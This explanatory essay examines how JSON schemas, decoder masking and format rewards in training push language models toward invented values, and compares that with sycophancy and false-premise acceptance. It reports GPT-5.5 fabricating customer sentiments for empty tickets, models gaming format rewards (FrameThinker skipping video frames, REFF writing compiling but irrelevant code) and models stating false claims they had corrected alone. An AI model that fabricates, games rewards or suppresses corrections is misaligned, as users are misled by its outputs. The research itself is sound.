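Each token of the true answer has its own Z, the share of probability that the allowed tokens have at that step. Z cannot exceed 1, so dividing the answer's probability by each Z cannot lower it. If a two-token answer had a probability of 0.36, and the allowed tokens had 0.9 of the probability at the first step and 0.8 at the second, masking would raise the answer's probability to 0.36 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.50.

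A required field with no escape value breaks the condition that the format allow the true answer. On a ticket with no transcript, the truthful value is "unknown", and masking lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0. Had there been a transcript in which the customer expressed mixed feelings, the same mask would have raised the right value from 0.03 to 0.30. The proof therefore gives no reassurance about fabrication. (Usman's test of enforced decoding did not isolate this effect, since the models in it already invented reactions in prose.)

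In a similar experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but had the decoder block both words and allow only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, even though every review still had a suitable label. The researchers call this promising for filtering out forbidden words, but it should concern anyone designing a form, because the mismatch between the prompt's labels and the schema's labels changed the verdict on at least one review in twenty.

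### Does a right answer in the wrong format count?

In the proof, an answer counts as wrong if it does not fit the format. In the meeting example, the model without a mask would have written "1.5 hours" 54% of the time and "90" 40% of the time. A person would accept either, so by a person's standard the accuracy is 94%. By the proof's standard it is only 40%, because "1.5 hours" is not a whole number of minutes. With the mask, accuracy is 40% by both standards. The mask therefore does not reduce accuracy by the proof's standard, but a person reading the entries would find 60% of the meeting lengths wrong instead of 6%.

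The same choice affects the team's experiments. When Llama 3 8B had to solve GSM8K problems in JSON, enforcement raised its accuracy from 42.1% to 71.8%. Without enforcement, software could read only 58.7% of the answers, but about 72% of those were right, the same share as with enforcement. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7%, but almost none of its unenforced answers counted as readable. The researchers reject even correct JSON if the model wraps it in code-block markers, because the prompt did not ask for them. Enforcement therefore seems to have made these answers usable without making the models better at arithmetic.

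Enforcement did correct some answers when the schema specified their length. Each answer in the team's main Last Letter test has exactly four letters. One model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning, then answered "oya". A rule requiring four letters turned this into "oyaa". For Qwen3-8B in JSON, enforcing the format alone left accuracy at 75.6%, and adding the four-letter rule raised it to 79.6%. Kurt's schema also had a four-letter rule, so his similar gain of four points may have come from that rule.

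Prompts seem to matter much more than masking here. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B answered 2% of Last Letter questions correctly in enforced JSON, compared with 71.3% when it reasoned freely and a second step put the answer into JSON. Kurt got 77% from what appears to be the same model, also in enforced JSON, but his prompt included a full worked example, which theirs lacked. Differences in scoring may account for part of the gap between the two enforced-JSON results, but neither study found an effect of masking nearly that large for this model on this task.

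### Separating the request from the enforcement

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the loss from the prompt and the loss from the decoder separately. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt requesting the format, then with the same prompt while the decoder enforced the format. They counted a right answer even if its format was broken, so enforcement could not raise a score just by making an answer readable.

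The researchers examined 72 combinations of model, format and reasoning task across the six open-weight models. The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations. In 36 of those, requesting the format in the prompt was enough to produce the effect, and in the other three, enforcement by the decoder was the sole cause. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6.

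Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. Most of the accuracy loss remained even when the model was given a formal description of the format or a few examples, so the loss does not seem to come from models misunderstanding the format.

The average loss from enforcement is small, but some tasks have larger losses. The table shows the changes for competition mathematics in JSON, averaged over several prompts.

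| Model | Free text | Change with JSON requested | Change with JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Here the average loss is 6.6 points when the prompt requests the format and 11 when the decoder enforces it. Enforcement nearly doubled the loss for both Qwen models and SmolLM3. The request still causes more of the loss on average, but a developer using one of those three models for mathematics in JSON has good reason to worry about the decoder too.

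When the prompt merely requested a format, average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 2.5 points for the three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano), with the largest gains on the logic puzzles. It fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether training on structured output explains the newer models' better results.

One of these models, GPT-5.4 nano, still failed badly under enforcement. It did fine with enforced JSON, but its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points with enforced XML. Instead of doing the calculations, it filled the answer with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7% on the same enforced XML prompt, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. The researchers think that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.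 The request for XML cannot explain the drop, because the model handled XML well without enforcement.

### Solving first and formatting afterward

If a model loses accuracy because it reasons and formats at the same time, it should do better when it does them separately. Lee and colleagues tested this with two-pass generation. The model first answers in free text, from a prompt that doesn't mention a format. In a second call, it receives that answer and rewrites it in the required format.

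Using two passes significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations, compared with answering directly in the format, and reduced it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points. In several cases, accuracy was higher than in free text. Changing the format alone could not cause this, so the second pass must sometimes have completed or corrected the answer, or made it easier for the scoring software to find.

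Thinking before a single formatted answer gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points. It improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, eight of them on logic puzzles. The format hardly affected the thinking. Fewer than 3% of its sentences were about formatting, and its length depended mainly on the question.

Thinking did not help on writing tasks. When a prompt asked for LaTeX, Qwen3-8B's writing score was 13.7 points lower than for free text, and a second pass cut that loss to 6.1 points. Scores were still lower when the judge was given the text without its LaTeX commands, so the markup alone does not explain the loss.

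Some methods separate reasoning from formatting within a single output. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), for example, lets the model reason freely before enforcing the format.

Shorter answers may partly explain the loss. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free-text and formatted answers to the same questions. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of the pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong least often when the length barely changed, and more than 40% turned wrong when the format shortened or lengthened the answer most.

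This correlation may also reflect ordinary variation between answers. The models chose tokens partly at random and answered each question once per condition, so some right answers would have turned wrong on a second try in free text too. Questions that a model is uncertain about may also produce answers of very different lengths. Overall, about a quarter of right answers turned wrong in the formatted version, but average accuracy fell by only a few points, so many wrong answers must have turned right. Comparing two free-text answers to the same question would show how many of these changes are ordinary variation.

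### Larger losses from enforcement

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reaches the opposite conclusion about the main cause. It tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs per condition and thinking turned off.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

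Llama's score fell 3.4 points when the prompt asked for JSON and another 25.3 when the decoder enforced it. The other two models scored higher with JSON than in free text, even with enforcement. The book's general claim that the loss comes from the decoder therefore rests mostly on one model. Its advice to test enforcement on the exact model one plans to use is sound whether or not that claim holds.

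*The Constraint Tax* also found large losses in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. On two-step arithmetic, enforcing the schema reduced the share of right answers from 32.2% to 5.3%. But without enforcement, only 3.3% of outputs were both right and valid, so about nine in ten right answers were in outputs that broke the schema. The schema had room only for an answer, so some of those outputs may have broken it because the model wrote out the steps.

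In a smaller test of four models, accuracy was 26.8% with the answer-only schema and 36.5% when the schema also had a field for reasoning. It was 40.7% when the models solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterward. Unlike the models that lost accuracy in the main test, SmolLM2 became more accurate with enforcement, because it had been very poor at producing JSON on its own.

In a calendar task, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request into a JSON object with a date, time, length, attendee and topic. All 200 outputs fit the schema with a prompt alone, and all 200 still did when the decoder enforced it, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the new errors were in the length of the meeting. In one case, a user asked for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180.

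### Can these results be reconciled?

The calendar result is hard to reconcile with how masking works. If every output already fits the schema, a mask that blocks only invalid text has almost nothing to block, and the answers should stay nearly the same. The same study's object-tracking task has this problem too. Without enforcement, 98.7% of its outputs were valid, so such a mask could change accuracy by about 1.3 points at most, but accuracy fell by 12.5 points.

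Something else must have changed. The decoder may have been stricter than the program that checked the outputs. For example, it may have blocked code blocks, extra spaces or a different order of fields that the checker might accept. Forcing the model away from its usual wording early in an output could then affect a later value, even if the decoder never blocked the right one. The prompts may also have differed. The calendar prompt in the paper does not list the required fields, but every prompt-only answer included them, so the full prompt presumably contained more than the paper prints.

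The software used to run a model can also affect its score. SmolLM2 scored differently under the same schema when the researchers switched programs. A loss attributed to the decoder may therefore come from how a particular program implements the schema.

A plausible explanation for Llama's 25-point loss is that enforcement kept the model from reasoning in prose first. When a prompt merely requests JSON, a model can solve the problem in prose and put the JSON at the end, as Nguyen and colleagues found among their unenforced outputs. When JSON is enforced from the first token, the model has to reason inside the JSON or skip the reasoning. This would also make the result consistent with their proof, which assumes the same reasoning with and without the mask. They say that when the mask applies to the reasoning too, it could help or hurt.

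The book's chapter on this experiment does not include the schema, so the explanation remains a guess. A large loss would be unsurprising if the schema had no reasoning field or put the answer first. If the schema had a reasoning field before the answer, Llama's loss would be much stronger evidence that the decoder caused it.

Task difficulty accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Qwen3-8B lost about nine points on competition mathematics when Lee and colleagues requested JSON, but gained four on the book's school-level problems. Nguyen and colleagues also found no loss at that level, where the model scored 90.9% in enforced JSON and 90.1% when it reasoned freely and formatted the answer later. Shorter or more awkward working probably does less harm when a problem is easy for the model.

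Every question in these reasoning tests had a true answer. Lee and colleagues' average of −1.6 points for enforcement is therefore little evidence of what happens when a form requires a model to choose a sentiment for a customer whose words it never received.

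## Why would training teach a model to put format before truth?

Usman requested the form only in the prompt, so GPT-5.5 could have refused in prose, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Instead, it invented sentiments for customers whose words nobody had written down, which makes training a natural place to look for an explanation. Usman suggests that developers train models to follow a schema as a hard rule but to abstain only as a soft preference, and that models follow the hard rule when the two conflict. The sharp differences among the Claude models also suggest that training matters. But no published experiment found so far has trained the same model in different ways and measured how often each version invents values in forms. The case for this explanation rests on reward calculations and on experiments with other tasks.

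### Format is easier to check than truth

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Format is easy to reward because a program can check whether an answer to any prompt is valid JSON with every required field, without knowing the right answer. Rewarding truth requires a right answer to compare with, which someone usually has to supply. Justified abstention is even harder to reward, because someone has to establish, for example, that a support ticket contains no evidence of the customer's mood. The training set also needs tickets that do contain such evidence, or the model could earn the full reward by always abstaining. If a developer combines all three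 rewards, the one for format will probably be the most consistent, and the model may learn it best.

Developers use rewards for correct formatting in training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, describes a typical scheme that gives 1 for correct formatting and 0 or −1 otherwise. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) covers similar work on JSON, including a project with about 40,000 schemas and a program that checks outputs against them.

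Training examples can also leave out abstention. For *Think Inside the JSON* (2025), a language model wrote JSON documents with every field filled and then turned them into prose, so that another model could learn to recover the JSON from the prose. The prose in these examples therefore contains a value for every field. A model trained only on examples like these would never practice leaving a field blank.

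How much weight format had in the training of GPT-5.5 is not public.

### What a guess earns

Suppose a developer trains a model on support tickets with a sentiment field. The right sentiment earns 1 point, and a wrong one or a null earns 0. Any reply that fits the schema earns an additional 0.2 points. On one ticket, the model's best guess is "frustrated", which has a 30% chance of matching the developer's answer.

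The expected reward for guessing is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 = 0.5. If the schema allows null, writing it earns 0.2. Explaining in prose that the ticket has too little evidence earns nothing, because the reply doesn't fit the schema. The last column below shows the expected rewards if the developer also deducts 1 point for a wrong sentiment.

| Reply | Expected reward, no penalty | Expected reward, penalty of 1 |
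|---|---|---|
| "frustrated" | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| null, if the schema allows it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| An honest explanation in prose | 0 | 0 |

As long as the model sometimes guesses and sometimes abstains, training will favor whichever gets more reward on average. The model doesn't need to calculate which one that is.

Null becomes the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. If the schema does not allow null, the model also loses 0.2 points for format when it abstains, so the penalty has to exceed 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, which is two thirds higher.

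The effect is clearest when a guess has no chance of being right. Without the format reward, guessing and refusing would both earn nothing, so training would favor neither. With it, a made-up sentiment earns 0.2, while an honest refusal still earns nothing.

Real format rewards vary in size. *CAS* (2026), a method for training models to search, gives 0.2 for a wrong answer in a fully valid format. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code, deducts 0.9 for an invalid format. If the developer in the example deducted 0.9 for breaking the form instead of adding 0.2 for following it, the penalty for a wrong sentiment would have to exceed 1.71 before a refusal in prose became the better choice.

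### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about question answering in general. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or blank one. Under that rule, leaving a question blank is never the best choice, however unsure the student is, because a guess might earn the point.

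"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, IFEval, uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions such as "no commas". The program does not check whether the answer is true, so a false statement without commas can get full marks.

Their proposed remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and to deduct points for mistakes:

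penalty for a wrong answer = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. At 75%, it is 3, although the paper prints 2, which would correspond to a threshold of about 67%. At 30%, it is 0.43, as in the ticket example.

In this account, a model can always say "I don't know", but it gets no points for it. A mandatory field with no option for "unknown" is worse, because the model cannot admit ignorance without breaking the format and losing points for that too. Kalai and colleagues do not discuss this case, though two of their opening examples include a format constraint. One asks for Kalai's birthday and says "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. There was no free-text version for comparison, so the example does not show whether the format contributed.

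The proof shows which answers score best on such tests, but finding out whether the tests shaped any particular model would require training models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also argue that models would make up facts even before reinforcement learning. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. So a preference for format is not needed to explain fabrication in general, and most of the open-weight models in Usman's test invented reactions in prose too.

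### When a model learns the format but not the task

Format rewards have also distracted models from the task during training. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a model to research medical questions, and at first gave it points for format whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily, while the score for correct answers fluctuated without improving. When the researchers gave format points only for correct answers, both scores rose. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the researchers changed the reward and saw the model's behavior change.

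*FrameThinker* (2025) describes a more specific version of the problem. The model was supposed to examine selected frames of a long video before answering, but it could lose the format reward if it made any mistake in requesting a frame. It learned to skip the frames and answer immediately. The researchers explain that even a random guess safely earned this reward, so they dropped it.

The tendency to put format before truth should be strongest when the problem is hard and the format is easy, according to a mathematical analysis in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025). A support ticket with no transcript is an extreme case, because the model can easily fill in the sentiment field but no sentiment would be correct.

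Giving format points only for correct answers, as *QuarkMedSearch* did, still does not reward a model for abstaining. In the ticket example, a guess would earn 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 on average and null would earn nothing, so training would encourage the model to improve its answers but not to leave the field blank.

### Training on format alone

An older experiment seems to contradict the hypothesis. *REFF* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B with a reward of 1 for following the format and −1 for breaking it. The reward ignored content, but the training method penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. The table shows the results of training on four tasks together, but only for the three that have a quality score.

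| Task | Format followed | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking names in a text | 84.8% → 99.7% | 88.3 → 93.1 |
| Splitting speech into captions | 21.6% → 100% | 47.3 → 40.9 |
| Translating technical German | 52.3% → 97.2% | 32.2 → 35.3 |

Quality rose on two tasks and fell on one, so rewarding format alone does not always make answers worse. Translation was one of the tasks that improved. Its "format" was a rule about vocabulary, such as translating "Exanthem" as "rash", so a model that follows the rule is more likely to choose the right word.

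The paper's abstract reports a much larger gain for captions, from 47.3 to 61.6. That gain came from training on captions with correct answers, which by itself raised the score to 63.6. Adding the format reward afterward lowered the score by two points, while the share of correctly formatted captions rose from 38.2% to 75.5%.

The fourth task was to turn a description of a chemistry experiment into code for a laboratory robot. When Yao and colleagues trained a model on this task alone, the share of programs that compiled rose from 13.3% to 52.6%. In their example, the model had learned to write short, simple code that compiled but had nothing to do with the experiment. They did not score the content of these programs, so it is unclear how often this happened.

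The chemistry example fits the hypothesis well. The other three tasks suggest that format rewards do less harm when the model can already do the task and the input contains the information it needs. None of the four tasks required the model to recognize that an answer was missing.

### Do instructions compete with the task?

The reward explanation would be more convincing if models also followed instructions at the expense of the task in ordinary use. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 models in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. For each problem that a model solved correctly, they derived five constraints that its solution already met, on method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with those constraints added.

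SustainScore is the share of previously solved problems that the model still solves when given extra instructions. It would be 100% if those instructions did no harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, at 91.4%, with 96.7% in mathematics and 85.0% on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but solved only 50.8% of the programming problems again, so a model can be good at following instructions and still fail at problems it had solved before when it gets more instructions.

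A simpler explanation for part of the loss is that the test includes only problems the model solved the first time, so any change that affects its answers can only lower the score. Qi and colleagues checked this by rewording the mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions, without adding constraints. Across six models, the score fell by an average of 5.4 points with rewording alone and 10.6 points with the constraints. The first drop is about half the size of the second, though they call it negligible.

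A separate test on mathematics problems required eight models to use between one and 16 particular keywords. On average, they satisfied over 94% of the keyword requirements but solved only 84% of the problems. In another test, telling six models to prioritize the correct solution made almost no difference. They averaged 89.9% with that instruction and 89.4% without it.

Of the five types of constraint, structure did the least harm on average (85.0%), while length and keywords did the most (about 77% each). The structure constraints covered how an answer was organized and were looser than a JSON schema, so this ranking doesn't mean schemas are harmless.

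In some of the 50 cases the researchers inspected, the model had found the right solution but failed because it left out a unit or wrote the answer in the wrong pattern.

To look for a cause, the team measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. At each step, they took the smallest group of tokens that accounted for half the attention and counted how many belonged to the constraints, adjusting for the constraints' share of the text. This adjusted count was higher for failed solutions than for successful ones, and the gap grew toward the end. The constraints may have drawn attention away from the rest of the task, or models may attend more to the instructions when their solution is already poor. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

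*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gives another reason for caution about the idea of distraction. It found that failing one constraint barely predicted failing another, with an average correlation of 0.067. On average, each added constraint reduced the pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. These small losses can add up without any two instructions competing directly, although the study didn't measure whether the content was true.

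Qi and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics kept more of their performance under constraints than those trained on long examples of written reasoning. The comparison is preliminary, and the models came from different teams, so they differ in more than training method. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not necessarily teach a model to favor instructions over the task. The effect may depend on whether training rewards right answers or format.

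### Which constraints thinking helps

If training gives a model a general preference for following instructions, thinking might strengthen that preference by giving the model more time to plan how to comply. The false journal details in Niimi's references would fit that idea, but thinking doesn't always improve compliance.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Overall, thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, even though 10 to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

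Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points for constraints that require planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of an answer. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, where one stray punctuation mark can cause a failure. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally make the split suspect, but compliance rose and fell for the same groups in all four models from a different family, Hunyuan.

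Length explains much of the loss on exact form. Thinking made the final answers longer on average, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about two points.

Choosing ten journal articles is probably more like planning than like avoiding a comma, so these results are compatible with Niimi's. But they cannot explain the false details, because IFEval measures only whether responses follow instructions.

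### Rewarding an honest blank

Several teams now reward abstention during training. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". *TIAR* (2026) shows that a model then scores best by abstaining whenever it has less than a 50% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) lets the developer change the reward for abstaining, which moves this threshold. A reward of 0.2 would raise it to 60%.

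*Abstain-R1* (2026) addresses the conflict between format and abstention by requiring the model to write "I don't know" in the same answer box it uses for ordinary answers. The model earns the format reward whether it answers or abstains, so "I don't know" works as an escape value during training.

These methods train models on questions with a single answer. For a form with many fields, the scoring rule in Zhang and colleagues' *ExtractBench* could be a good starting point, although they use it to test models, not train them. On a blank field, null counts as correct and an invented value counts as an error. On a field with a value, null and a wrong value count equally as errors. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by writing null when the field is more likely to be blank than its best guess is to be right. A developer could use this rule as a reward without choosing a penalty,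 but would need training documents with known blanks.

Rewarding abstention can also stall training. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, and if the model abstains every time, all the answers get the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyzes how training with penalties for errors can collapse, and presents this as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. To prevent a collapse, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining between batches of questions.

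A model can also find shortcuts to this reward. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that simple training on problems with missing premises made models reason much less. The researchers suspect that the models had partly learned to associate short reasoning with successful abstention. In response, they added a separate step in which the model first judges whether the problem is answerable, and they penalized final answers that contradict that judgment.

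## Is this the same failure as sycophancy or accepting a false premise?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to believe or want instead of the true one. False-premise acceptance is answering a question as though a false assumption in it were true. Both overlap with the errors caused by badly designed forms and can lead to the same false statement. But a form's errors may not come from a tendency to please the user, because when a required field has no escape value, such as "unknown", the model may be unable to answer honestly without breaking the form.

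Suppose a model knows that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. It could still give relativity as the reason in several situations:

- Sycophancy: A user writes, "I'm sure Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity," and the model agrees.
- False premise: A user asks when Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, and the model answers 1921.
- Format: A form asks for the prize-winning work and allows only "special relativity" or "general relativity", and the model picks one.

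### How the failures differ

| Failure | What favors the false answer | Does the model have the right answer? | Can it be honest and still follow the instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A person's stated belief or wish | Often | Yes |
| False-premise acceptance | An assumption in the question | Sometimes | Usually |
| Invented value in a required field | A field that must have a value | No, because the input has none | Only with an escape value |
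| False journal details | A requirement that the real paper does not meet | Probably | Only if it knows enough journal articles |

Sycophancy tests push a model toward one particular answer by telling it that a person believes or hopes that answer is correct. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) uses cues such as "I think the answer is X", or a professor who says it would make their day if the answer were X. A required sentiment field on a support ticket doesn't favor a particular answer, since any listed sentiment would satisfy it, including one that the user would be sorry to see.

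A user's belief and the task they request can also both make a model less likely to correct a false claim. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models false statements from academic subjects and asked either whether the statement was true or for study resources or papers about it. Most models objected less often when asked for resources, and less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. The researchers treat this as sycophancy, though the requests for resources also contain a false premise. None of the prompts set a schema or a word limit, so models can leave a false claim uncorrected even without a format constraint.

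Even when a model objects, the user may miss the objection. Replies to the requests for resources averaged about 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of them. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after reading an explicit correction, and 28.7% after an indirect one.

Within each failure, whether the model knows the right answer varies more than the table suggests. A ticket with no transcript has no sentiment for the model to know, although the model can recognize that the transcript is missing. A model can also know a fact but fail to use it, even when nobody is pressing it to be wrong. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists fit a description that included one deciding fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%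 across eight model setups, and many errors remained even when the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A model that gives a wrong answer despite knowing the relevant facts is therefore not necessarily being sycophantic.

### The same claim alone and inside a task

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested correction suppression directly in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026). They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 300 requests that each contain a false claim, then reviewed the requests by hand. One request is for the key features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", although the car launched in 2012.

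Each model received the request alone and then inside a task. The task included background about the user (such as "I am writing my graduation thesis"), output requirements (such as LaTeX or about 50 words), and an instruction that discouraged commentary (such as "no disclaimers needed"). DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when it received the Tesla request alone. When the task asked for LaTeX and formal academic prose, the model stated as fact that the car debuted in 2008.

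The suppression rate is the share of claims that a model corrected in isolation but stated as fact in a task. The last column comes from a separate test that seems to have used one combined task prompt per claim.

| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected alone and never stated as fact in a task | Suppression rate | Stated as fact with one task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
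| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% | – |

A model listed only as Qwen3.5 scored 4.3% in the separate test.

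### Ten chances to fail

The suppression rates are so high partly because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten task versions of each request and counted a claim as suppressed if the model stated it as fact in any of them. The 10.0% they report as GPT-5.1's correction rate is the share of claims that the model corrected when presented alone and then did not state as fact in any task version. It is not the share of task prompts that the model corrected.

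Ten tries can turn a small failure rate into a large one. If a model fails on 4% of task prompts, and each failure is independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to these figures, with 4.0% for one prompt and a suppression rate of 31.0%. The match is partly luck, because failures on the same claim are not really independent, but it shows how much the counting rule matters.

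The rule also affects the ranking. GPT-5.1 has the highest suppression rate, but DeepSeek-V3.2 failed twice as often with a single prompt. The single-prompt figures are more useful to a developer who wants to know how often an ordinary request will go wrong. The ten-try figures measure whether some ordinary wording can make the model accept the claim, and a fairer baseline for them would also have included ten rewordings of the request on its own.

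A large effect remains under either rule. In the single-prompt test, GPT-5.1 stated the false claim as fact in 0.7% of replies to the bare request and 30.0% of replies to the full task.

### Which instructions suppress the correction?

The team tested six models, adding one instruction at a time to the bare request to find out which parts of the task mattered. The table shows the average change in percentage points. Chen and colleagues report the first column of changes, and the other two are calculated from their results for individual models. A hedged reply builds on the false claim but includes some sign of doubt.

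| Added to the request | False claim stated as fact | False claim accepted with a hedge | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background about the user | +0.4 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Output format | +3.3 | +7.9 | +11.2 |
| Length limit | +8.9 | −2.0 | +7.0 |
| Style | +6.1 | +1.4 | +7.5 |
| Request for brevity | +2.2 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| No extra commentary | +10.1 | −2.8 | +7.3 |
| Everything combined | +32.6 | −1.2 | +31.4 |

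Going by the first column, layout contributes little to correction suppression. Asking for LaTeX or bullet points, for example, added 3.3 points, about a tenth of the combined effect. The instruction against commentary added three times as much.

If hedged replies also count as accepting the false claim, the output format had the largest effect of any single instruction. It mostly led models to go along with the claim while expressing some doubt. The length limit and the instruction against commentary made hedged replies rarer and flat statements more common, probably because a hedge is easy to cut from a short answer. The language-model judge and human raters disagreed most about whether a reply was a hedged acceptance or a quiet correction, so the middle column is less reliable than the first.

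Length limits and bans on commentary are also format constraints, and in that broader sense, format accounts for much of the effect. But the experiment did not include a JSON schema or a required field, so it provides little evidence about forms like the support ticket. The effects also varied widely between models. No single instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of flat statements above 1.4%, while the ban on commentary raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 3.3% to 28.7%.

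Some of the strongest instructions have nothing to do with format. In a test with increasingly insistent prompts, GPT-5.1 stated the claim as fact in 18.3% of replies under an ordinary ban on extra explanation. The rate rose to 61.0% at the next level, where the sample prompt includes "no need to verify the basics", and to 87.3% at the level after that. There, the sample prompt also introduces the user as an MIT professor, much like the cues in sycophancy tests. The rate fell to 38.0% when the prompt instructed the model to ignore its safety guidelines and not question the premise. The researchers suspect that such wording triggers refusals learned in safety training.

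### Does a longer limit help?

If models left out corrections for lack of space, they should include them when the word limit is higher. Chen and colleagues tested limits from 50 to 3,000 words and always kept the instruction against extra commentary. The table shows how often each model stated the false claim as fact.

| Word limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
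| 50 | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 500 | 29.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| 3,000 | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |
| None | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse when asked for 3,000 words than for 50, so lack of space cannot be the main reason. This fits the Phare result, where even the brief prompts left room for a denial. Perhaps any stated length makes the prompt look like a writing assignment, in which the model is expected to write up the facts the user supplies.

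The researchers describe a sharp drop in the rate when the limit is removed, which holds for Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.1 had almost the same rate with a 3,000-word limit as with none. They capped replies at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so no model could have used the longest limit in full.

### Does the model notice the error?

Chen and colleagues argue that the model registers the error but does not act on it. To test this, they examined the internal computations of Qwen3.5-9B as it processed the 134 claims that it had corrected when they were presented alone but accepted when they were part of a task. The model has 32 layers, each of which updates every token's hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token and its context.

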